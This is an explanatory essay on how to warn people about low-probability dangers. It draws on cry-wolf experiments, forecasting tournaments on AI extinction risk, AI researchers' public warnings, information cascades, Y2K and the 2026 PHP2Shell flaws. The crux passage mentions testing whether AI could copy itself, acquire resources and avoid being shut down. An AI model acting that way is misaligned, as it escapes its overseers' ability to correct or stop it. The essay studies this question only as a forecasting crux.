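| Recommendation only | 62% | 86% |
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

A recommendation alone worked best for telling students to carry on as usual, while a probability alone was better for persuading them to do something unusual, which is the aim of most warnings. Giving both worked nearly as well as the better method in each case. The pattern was the same in another version where protection cost only 25 tokens, so that going without it was the unusual choice. This suggests that students weren't just being cautious.

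Bolton and Katok think bare recommendations did worse because they sound certain and so lose more credibility when they turn out wrong. They estimate that each earlier wrong forecast cut the odds of a student following an alarm by about 9 per cent if the student saw only recommendations, and by about 5 per cent otherwise. In a follow-up, they explained to some students how they had worked out the recommendation. This slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect but didn't significantly increase how often students followed the advice.

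In the expensive version, an alarm meant that a loss was more than 75 per cent likely, so the experiment gives little evidence about a 5 per cent risk, where the number itself may reassure people. In another of LeClerc's experiments, salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was above about 17 per cent. When the chance was between 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a forecast temperature. Anyone who gives a low probability should therefore also say that it is high enough to act on.

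Forecasters can also make a small risk sound important by comparing it with the usual risk, for example by saying that the odds of a freeze are six times higher than on a typical winter night. LeClerc tested this too, and on ordinary nights, students who saw such comparisons made worse decisions and trusted the forecasts less than students who saw probabilities. A comparison may still be useful next to the probability, but it shouldn't replace it.

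### The boy who cried "5% chance of wolf"

People can mishear a warning as a prediction, even when the warning states a low probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post by Kat Woods on the Effective Altruism Forum, a boy shouts that there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find no wolf and call him an alarmist. The next day he hears rustling and shouts the same thing, and only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all.

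The villagers had learned almost nothing from the first two days. If the boy's figure of 5 per cent a day was right, there was a 90 per cent chance that no wolf would come on either day. If they had started out thinking it equally likely that he was right and that there were no wolves, they should still have given him a 47 per cent chance of being right after two false alarms. They would have needed 59 false alarms in a row to rule out his figure at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

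By the same arithmetic, three warnings are far too few to show that the boy was good at estimating. A boy who said "5 per cent" at every rustle could be wrong for years before anyone could tell. Researchers who warn about AI face the villagers' complaint too, and we can't tell from the story alone whether they deserve it.

A reader of the post pointed out that the boy's shout could mean two things. He might mean that a wolf has a 5 per cent chance of coming on any evening, in which case the villagers should build a fence rather than run outside. Or he might shout whenever he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a wolf is already in the village, and people would start to ignore him as they ignore car alarms. Another reader suggested copying counter-terrorism officials, who agree in advance on alert levels and a response to each. At 5 per cent, two villagers could go and look with a torch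 while the rest stayed in bed.

### Rewriting a warning

The engineer could make either of the boy's mistakes if she told the council only this:

> The dam is unsafe. You must act now, before it is too late.

The councillors can't tell from this how likely a failure is, when it might happen or what she wants them to do. If the dam is still standing in a year, they will think she was wrong. She could say instead:

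> I think there is about a 5 per cent chance that the dam will fail in the next twelve months. It will probably hold even if you do nothing. But the seepage at its foot has doubled since March, and a failure would flood 400 homes. I am asking you to lower the reservoir by two metres and pay for test drilling. Together they will cost about $300,000 and take six weeks. If the drilling finds solid clay, I will lower my estimate to below 0.1 per cent and tell you to refill the reservoir. If the seepage turns cloudy, I will raise it to above 20 per cent and ask you to move people out of the lower streets.

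Now the councillors can compare the cost with the danger. If a failure would cost the town $1 billion, spending $300,000 is worthwhile even if it lowers the chance of failure only from 5 to 4.97 per cent. They can also disagree with one part, such as the cost of the drilling, without dismissing the whole warning.

The time span matters because a 5 per cent chance over fifty years is only about 0.1 per cent a year, which would leave plenty of time for more study. The councillors also need it to know when the warning expires. If she repeats the warning in June, they should count it as the same one, not as a second prediction that failed.

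Saying what would change her mind gives the councillors something to check. It also lets her withdraw the warning without embarrassment if the drilling finds solid clay, because she said she would. The councillors may take less notice of her at the meeting if she says the dam will probably hold. But if it is still standing a year later, that sentence will do the most to protect her credibility, because the minutes will show that she expected it to hold.

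### The temptation to exaggerate

The engineer may suspect that the council will ignore a 5 per cent chance but act on a 50 per cent one. With 400 homes below the dam, giving the higher figure can seem responsible. If the councillors have learned to discount what they hear because other people exaggerate, they may also take an honest figure to mean a lower risk than she intends.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment gives this argument some support. One group got false alarms because half of its possible forecasts overstated the chance of extreme weather by 45 percentage points. After nine such seasons, people in that group still offered 305 points for protection if they got a warning and 170 if they didn't. Anyone who only wanted them to buy protection might conclude that exaggeration works.

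But exaggeration works at the expense of the people being warned. When the forecasts exaggerated, the true chance of extreme weather averaged 27.5 per cent, so protection was worth about 138 points to someone who cared only about the average result. If people offered about 300 points in those seasons too, they were willing to pay more than twice what it was worth. The participants also had no other forecaster to turn to and could discover the exaggeration only by experience, whereas a town council can hire a second engineer.

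The engineer also loses credibility much faster by exaggerating than by giving an honest low figure. Suppose the councillors initially think her figures are equally likely to be honest or ten times too high. If she says the dam has a 50 per cent chance of failing each year and it holds for three years, the probability they should assign to her being honest falls to about 13 per cent. If she says 5 per cent, it falls only to about 47 per cent.

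Excessive or exaggerated warnings may also lead people to ignore warnings from other sources. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, told Nautilus that people who get too many phone alerts about missing persons may turn the alerts off and then miss one about a deadly tornado. Similarly, a council that catches one engineer inflating her figures may start to discount her colleagues' figures.

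She can describe vividly what a failure would do to 400 homes without overstating how likely it is. Before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the National Weather Service acknowledged people's doubts but still asked those who thought the storm was "over-hyped and exaggerated" to err on the side of caution.

### After a false alarm

The first step after a false alarm is to tell people quickly that they are safe. On 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a mistaken phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The correction took 38 minutes, and in that time some people called their families because they thought they were about to die. In a later survey, one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more prepared to take precautions next time.

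People also need to know why the alarm was false. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre, says that people who understand the reason will usually respond as well to the next warning. The briefing gives no figures for this, but it is plausible because many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed thought of false alarms as warnings without good cause.

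What to say after a false alarm depends on what happened. If a siren malfunctioned, the people in charge should apologise and repair it. Carnation got a new system in late 2023, but residents complained that it was too quiet, and a few months later it gave the eighth false alarm. If a tornado missed the town, forecasters can show people how close it came. If the engineer gave a 5 per cent chance that the dam would fail and it held, she has nothing to apologise for. The briefing compares such a warning to fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down, but someone who said the dam would certainly fail can't use that defence.

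She should also tell the council what she thinks now. A quiet year is weak evidence that her 5 per cent estimate was too high, but the drilling may have shown that it was. If so, she should say that she overestimated the danger and explain what she misread. She shouldn't claim that lowering the reservoir saved the town unless she has evidence that the dam would otherwise have failed.

The next warning may be the hardest to give, because someone who has just been embarrassed by a false alarm will be tempted to wait until she is certain. But Ripberger and colleagues' results suggest that missed alarms also reduce trust. If the seepage returns the following spring and she again puts the chance at 5 per cent, she should tell the council as plainly as she did the first time.

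## Persuading people who think the danger is small

An engineer can word her warning well and still face a councillor who thinks the dam has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, not 5 per cent. More argument may not change the councillor's estimate much. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested argument on people who disagreed about much larger dangers and found that it changed their views very little.

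### Paying people to persuade

In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent June to October 2022 forecasting nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats to humanity. About half were experts on these threats and half were superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy mostly on events less than two years ahead. They worked in teams and revised their forecasts as they read one another's reasons.

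Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the people who made them. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that the organisers instead rewarded people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. The groups finished with these median forecasts.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
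|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| A catastrophe from any cause kills at least 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when nobody will be able to embarrass them if they turn out to be wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That pattern also fits a sincere belief that AI will become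 dangerous only once it surpasses people. The most worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is better evidence for the paper's explanation.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback on a forecast usually took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. His dozen teammates were also mostly anonymous. Another participant doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42 per cent had been to an effective altruism meeting, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

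The numbers may be less reliable than they look. When the institute surveyed the public, people who stated the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording would have affected tournament participants much less, but nobody had tested that.

### Eight weeks with the other side

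The institute then tried again with fewer people and more conversation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

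At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 per cent. "Existential catastrophe" covered extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median was 0.12 per cent and the worried participants' median was 20 per cent.

Even that small change had little to do with argument. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. None of the six said that a sceptic had persuaded them to worry less, though one mentioned learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arose.

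Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because afterwards each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other would have put them. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have brought agreement. But the researchers had picked people who disagreed strongly, most of whom had already thought about the subject. A councillor who has never considered the dam may be much easier to persuade.

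### What they still disagreed about

The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance and the worried group gave 40 per cent.

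Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone, but this mattered less. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of people by 2100, the sceptics still put the probability at 1 per cent and the worried group at 32 per cent.

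The sceptics had started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong. The worried group thought that survival would require many things to go right, and noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Each group had broken the outcome it doubted into many steps, which made that outcome look less likely.

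Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates. They and the participants came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

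That average is small partly for a mathematical reason. If people are consistent, their estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. So a consistent sceptic at 0.1 per cent can't expect more than a one in ten chance of ever reaching 1 per cent. According to Karger, the sceptics thought there was only about a 1 per cent chance that METR would find those abilities, but said that if it did, their estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to about 1 per cent. So it can be worth agreeing on a crux even when one side is almost sure it will never matter.

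The sceptics wanted evidence of AI actually seeking power or acquiring lethal technology, and were rarely persuaded by theoretical arguments. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. People in both groups also said they would change their estimates substantially if others in their own group did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people expect those they trust to have good reasons for changing their minds, though the researchers couldn't rule out a wish to fit in.

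### Who has been right so far?

If one group had a better track record, the other might have a reason to defer to it. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate on them. As individuals, neither group beat a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change.

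Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

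The experts did better on these four questions but worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

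The institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and how likely they thought any of the long-term disasters were, so neither sceptics nor worried people can dismiss the other side as bad forecasters. The results do bear on how soon advanced AI might arrive, so someone who gave a low estimate because it seemed very far off now has a reason to raise that estimate. A mathematics medal gives little reason to do so to someone who simply thinks that killing everyone is nearly impossible.

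Experts and superforecasters can agree about less extreme harm. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. This was a different panel answering a question about much smaller disasters, so it doesn't show that the groups now agree about the risk of extinction. But someone who wants better protection against failures in power grids or hospitals could argue from these forecasts without mentioning extinction.

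### Four similar warnings, four different receptions

The forecasters barely changed one another's minds, but much of the public suddenly began to pay attention to a warning it had heard before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several people who warned about AI as they left leading companies.

| Who left | What they warned | Views of the post on X |
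|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | A 10 to 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe | None given; he spoke to the *New York Times* |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI companies were "gambling with our lives" | More than 100 million within days |

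The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, writes that Coxon's total reached 169 million views five days after he posted, 28 times Leike's. That fits Lichtenberg's figures, but both writers probably took them from the counter on X, which doesn't show how many people saw a post because one person can view it several times.

Expertise can't explain the difference. Hinton is a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, while Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), his main complaint was how fast companies were moving towards AI that could improve itself. Hinton and Leike had raised similar fears.

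Politicians responded to Coxon within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Lichtenberg found no comparable response to the earlier warnings.

One possible explanation is that Coxon's colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, said he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Another safety researcher there called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building. paddo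 concludes that they never disagreed about the facts. Amodei claimed less agreement than that, but his response shows that persuading someone of a danger may not persuade him to stop.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is public anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Most Americans came to oppose them around February and March 2026, and by September 77 per cent were worried about rising electricity prices. People who already disliked the industry may have been more receptive to warnings that it was dangerous. But Sharma posted just as opinion was turning and got far fewer views than Leike had two years earlier, when hardly anyone objected to data centres. Sharma's warning was also vaguer than Coxon's, which accused two named companies of acting irresponsibly. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much each of these differences mattered.

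### How people copy one another

Chance may have played a part too, because an early burst of attention can attract more. In what economists call an information cascade, people sensibly copy what others have done and ignore their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Ann, Bob and Carol face the same choice one after another. Each can see what those before them chose but not why.

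Suppose people are deciding whether to share a warning that is equally likely to be true or false. Each person has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. They share the warning if it seems more likely to be true than false, and toss a coin if the two seem equally likely.

| Person | Private evidence suggests | Chance the warning is true, given everything they know | What they do |
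|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | True | 70% | Shares it |
| Bob | False | 50% | Tosses a coin, then shares it |
| Carol | False | 57% | Shares it |
| Dan | False | 57% | Shares it |

Carol knows that Ann's evidence favoured the warning and thinks Bob's probably did too, so she shares it whatever her own evidence is. Dan therefore learns nothing from Carol, and everyone after him is in the same position. A newcomer who sees a thousand people sharing the warning should put the chance that it is true at 75 per cent, the same as if only Ann and Bob had shared it. If the first four people had compared their evidence, they would have put the chance at about 16 per cent.

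On these figures, the crowd settles on the wrong answer about 25 per cent of the time, while one person judging alone is wrong 30 per cent of the time. A thousand people agreeing is therefore only slightly better evidence than one person's opinion. A crowd can dismiss a warning in the same way. If Ann and Bob had both ignored the warning, Carol and everyone after her would have ignored it too, even if their own evidence suggested it was true.

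Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that such agreement is fragile. Carol is only slightly inclined to share the warning, so somewhat better evidence would change her mind. An engineer who came next, with evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time, would trust it over the crowd if it suggested that the warning was false. People who knew how good her evidence was would then go back to relying on their own evidence. Likewise, someone facing a calm crowd can do more by showing what she has measured than by finding another person who agrees with her.

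In an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often still. Lichtenberg takes the idea from the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein. Suppose Carol hears a warning from five friends who all read the same post. If the post has a 70 per cent chance of being right, she should be 70 per cent sure, but she will be almost 99 per cent sure if she treats her friends as five independent sources.

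Both kinds of cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right, or that he was more likely to be right than Sharma. Hubinger's support is better evidence, because he works on the problem and has seen how the company handles it. But he and the colleagues who backed Coxon share an employer and much of the same information.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

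Some critics think that warnings of extinction do damage even when they are sincere. The 2023 *Nature* editorial that called such talk fearmongering argued that it distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Politicians have limited time, and if a parliament will pass only one law on AI this year, a law about superintelligence might replace one that protects people wrongly refused a loan by a faulty program.

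The usual reply is that worry about one danger doesn't have to reduce worry about another, and that many precautions help with both. For example, a company that has to let outsiders test its models may learn both that a model is biased and that it can help someone make a weapon. There is some support for this reply from 2026, when warnings of extinction reached their largest audience and Americans also grew more worried about electricity bills. But this doesn't show how much attention present harms would have received without those warnings. The critics' point is strongest when people have to choose, such as when a foundation divides a fixed budget, and weakest when one rule would serve both purposes.

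### What the engineer can still try

The engineer could try to start a cascade by asking a few popular residents to repeat her warning. That might work, but it would give the councillor no better reason to believe her. She would do better to ask him what would change his mind. She has already told the council that solid clay would reassure her. If he says cloudy seepage would worry him, they can look for both. If he says only that he would follow the county's dam inspector, she should take her measurements to the inspector.

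The two sides should agree beforehand on who will check, by when, and what each result would mean. Yudkowsky argued that AGI would never have a fire alarm, but a test that both sides have accepted in advance can partly serve as one. The test needs careful wording. The forecasters in the 2026 survey estimated when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, because the company had already released them. Without a written definition, each side could have claimed to be right.

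An agreed test also commits the person who warns to changing her mind if the result goes against her. The worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study said they would worry less if METR had still not found those dangerous abilities by 2030. If the engineer couldn't name a result that would reassure her, the councillor would have reason to doubt that she was responding to evidence.

She may not need to change his estimate. Suppose a failure would cost the town $1 billion and a measure would halve the risk. That measure is worth up to $500,000 to someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and up to $25 million to someone who puts it at 5 per cent, so they disagree only about measures that cost between those amounts. Lowering the reservoir and drilling would cost $300,000, so if those steps would halve the risk, he should support them even if he thinks she is badly wrong about the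 dam.

Forecasters who disagree about AI are in a similar position. One of the sceptics in 2023 said that a 1 per cent risk was a high one. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that most of humanity would die. That is probably right for cheaper measures, but it goes too far for drastic ones, since halting AI research for decades might be worthwhile at 25 per cent and not at 1. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the various dangers, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. However, they were dividing resources that somebody else had already agreed to provide, which is easier than deciding whether to provide them.

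Asking for something cheap can become a trick if the person asking is hiding a larger request. If the engineer already thinks the town will have to rebuild the dam for $40 million, she should say so when she asks for the drilling. The councillor can then approve the drilling without later feeling tricked into the rebuild.

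## Judging a warning after the fact

Suppose the council lowers the reservoir, and a year later the dam is still standing. The engineer may have saved 400 homes, or the dam may never have been in danger. The councillors would like to know which, because it affects how far they should trust her next warning. Whether the dam failed is a poor test of her judgement, though most people would use it, because she gave failure a 5 per cent chance and then helped to prevent it.

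### The prophet's paradox

The economist Alex Tabarrok named part of this problem in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox*. If people believe a warning and act in time to prevent the disaster, the person who warned them gets little credit. For example, people blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, but they would hardly have thanked him for avoiding it.

In the 1980s scientists warned that ozone depletion would cause more skin cancer. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible, and the disaster never came. A critic of Tabarrok's work on pandemics cited ozone depletion as an example of exaggeration, counting an averted disaster as a false alarm. This case is fairly easy to settle, because a hole had opened over Antarctica before the treaty and scientists knew which chemicals were destroying the ozone. It is harder to say how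 many cancers the treaty prevented, since that depends on models of a world without it.

The German philosopher Hans Jonas defended prophets of doom in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that they warn of disaster to prevent it, so it is deeply unjust to mock them later because things turned out well, when their warnings may be the reason.

But any alarmist can say this, even someone who claims that praying every night keeps the Moon from falling. Jonas's defence works only if the warning led people to do something that could have stopped the disaster, and if the disaster was otherwise likely enough to be worth preventing. Checking this requires evidence of what happens without the precaution. For the computer repairs made before the year 2000, such evidence comes from tests on unrepaired machines and from countries that started repairs late.

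### What the Y2K repairs prevented

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year. At the start of 2000, a program written this way could read the year as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest and expiry dates. This was the Y2K ("year 2000") bug.

In 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager published an article about the Y2K bug called "Doomsday 2000". According to Slate, at most about one in ten people at his talks was working on the problem. Three years later Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan suggested to President Clinton that the military might have to take command. Organisations around the world eventually spent an estimated $300 to $500 billion, though Thomas (2017) warns in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that there is little evidence for this figure. On 1 January 2000, almost nothing seemed to go wrong.

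Thomas led the international Y2K work of the consulting firm Deloitte, so he has an interest in showing that it was useful. But some of his examples come from tests of unrepaired machines. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear plant set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Chrysler turned a car factory's clocks to the last day of 1999, and the security system wouldn't let anybody in or out. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

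Other tests showed that some equipment was much safer than people feared. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that only a tenth used dates. About 4 per cent of those, or roughly three controllers, had a fault. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machines would fail. By the end of 1999, testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001 per cent, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The most frightening forecasts, in which power and transport collapsed, had relied heavily on those chips failing.

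Some systems did fail. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a botched repair. The worst case Thomas describes was in Britain, where a laboratory computer program used by nine hospitals began to miscalculate women's ages in January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had the syndrome.

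There were probably many more failures than anyone recorded. The Senate Special Committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. According to the Deseret News, the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

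### Did countries that spent little do as well?

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from places that prepared late. Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on preparations was wasted. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999. That September, the American senators were especially worried about breakdowns in Italy, China and Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. The United States and Australia made plans to evacuate embassy staff from some unprepared countries. But Italy had only minor trouble, such as courthouse computers that got prisoners' dates wrong by a century. Small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems.

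Even the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which had coordinated the work between countries, saw no significant difference between how early and late starters had fared. It thought late starters had done much the same work more cheaply. Repairing a line of code cost one or two dollars in 1996, but better tools later cut this to a few cents. Late starters also knew by then which equipment they could ignore. The Conversation adds that software companies sent out fixes worldwide, so people who had prepared protected those who hadn't.

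The centre also argued that the gap in spending was smaller than it looked. It used telephone lines as a rough measure of how many computers a country had. In 1999 the United States spent about $195 per line and Italy $97. But the 1999 figures leave out earlier years, when the Americans did much of their work. If the Americans spent $100 billion in all, as their government estimated, that comes to about $580 per line.

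Quiggin replies that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia could have too. This is a good criticism of Australia's policy, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to develop the tools. Quiggin also thinks most organisations should have repaired a few critical systems beforehand and fixed the rest if they failed. That would have been fine for a shop till, where the cashier would notice the failure, but dangerous for the hospital laboratories, where the program went on producing results that looked normal.

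Quiggin also points out that the incentives were lopsided. A manager who argued for waiting could save the company some money but would take the blame for any failure. A manager who repaired everything ran little risk, because if nothing happened he could say that the repairs had worked. With most rare disasters, the person who raises the alarm takes the risk, but here the sceptic did. In *Y2K*, a later look back, Quiggin writes that the sceptics were vindicated but got no credit.

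This weakens an argument that Congressman Stephen Horn made in January 2000. According to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), he said that boards of directors would never have let companies squander hundreds of millions of dollars on unnecessary repairs. But a board might well have allowed it if it feared lawsuits and its auditors were asking for proof that its systems would work.

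The repairs to large financial and government systems probably prevented much disruption, while the warnings about chips and unprepared countries were mostly false alarms. Nobody knows how much of the money was wasted. The Senate Special Committee judged the spending necessary. But Slate noted in 2009 that the committee's final report didn't look deeply into whether the money was well spent, and that no government, company or university had studied the question since.

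### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A more recent computer scare is harder to judge because its outcome is still open. About 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 the foundation that maintains it released emergency fixes for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let attackers run their own code on a server. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had found the bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif used AI to help build a working attack.

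The response took a lot of work and disrupted services. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October. Attackers had made millions of attempts by 22 October, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any succeed, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The vice-president of the German cyber agency said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than the agency had expected. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers had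 broken into a researcher's decoy servers by 26 October, but that there was still no mass attack.

People drew opposite conclusions from this. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that mass hacking had been "largely averted". The developer Luitjes (2026), in *I want my Wednesday back*, agreed that everyone should install the repairs soon, but complained about security companies that had told people to do it within 15 minutes. The security commentator Sanabria thought defenders had been lucky so far, because the published attack programs didn't seem to work and the firms with working ones were keeping them secret.

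Later reports haven't settled the matter. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the flaws as "ravaging" servers in early November, which doesn't fit the other accounts. On 3 December, Irei was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

The best evidence may eventually come from sites that didn't install the repairs. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. If attackers break into large numbers of unrepaired sites over the next year but can't get into repaired ones, the repairs prevented serious harm. If the unrepaired sites stay safe too, the flaws were probably too hard to exploit on a large scale, and the 15-minute deadline was a false alarm. Even then, installing a free repair for a critical flaw would have been sensible.

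### The forecaster's dilemma

When a disaster does happen, people give too much credit to whoever predicted it. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used a simulation to show why this can reward bad forecasters.

The simulation generated 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a predictable part and a larger part that was pure chance. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast exactly that. Another forecaster knew nothing about individual cases and always forecast the long-run average of zero. The extremist knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, a huge exaggeration given that only 5 per cent of outcomes were above 1.64.

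| Forecaster | Average error on all outcomes | Average error on the largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always gives the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average error was almost four times the perfect forecaster's, but the extremist did best on the largest 5 per cent. Outcomes that large are usually due partly to chance, which nobody can predict, so even a perfect forecast tends to be too low. The extremist's exaggeration happens to make up the difference. A journalist who compared forecasters only after record floods or crashes would therefore wrongly recommend the extremist.

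Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes how a financial doomsayer can take advantage of this by predicting a crash every year. He loses nothing while the economy is doing well, and when a crash comes he gets television interviews and book sales. Tichy proposes grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. If someone has often given a 10 per cent chance of a crash in the following year, a crash should have followed about one time in ten. This match between stated probabilities and results is called calibration.

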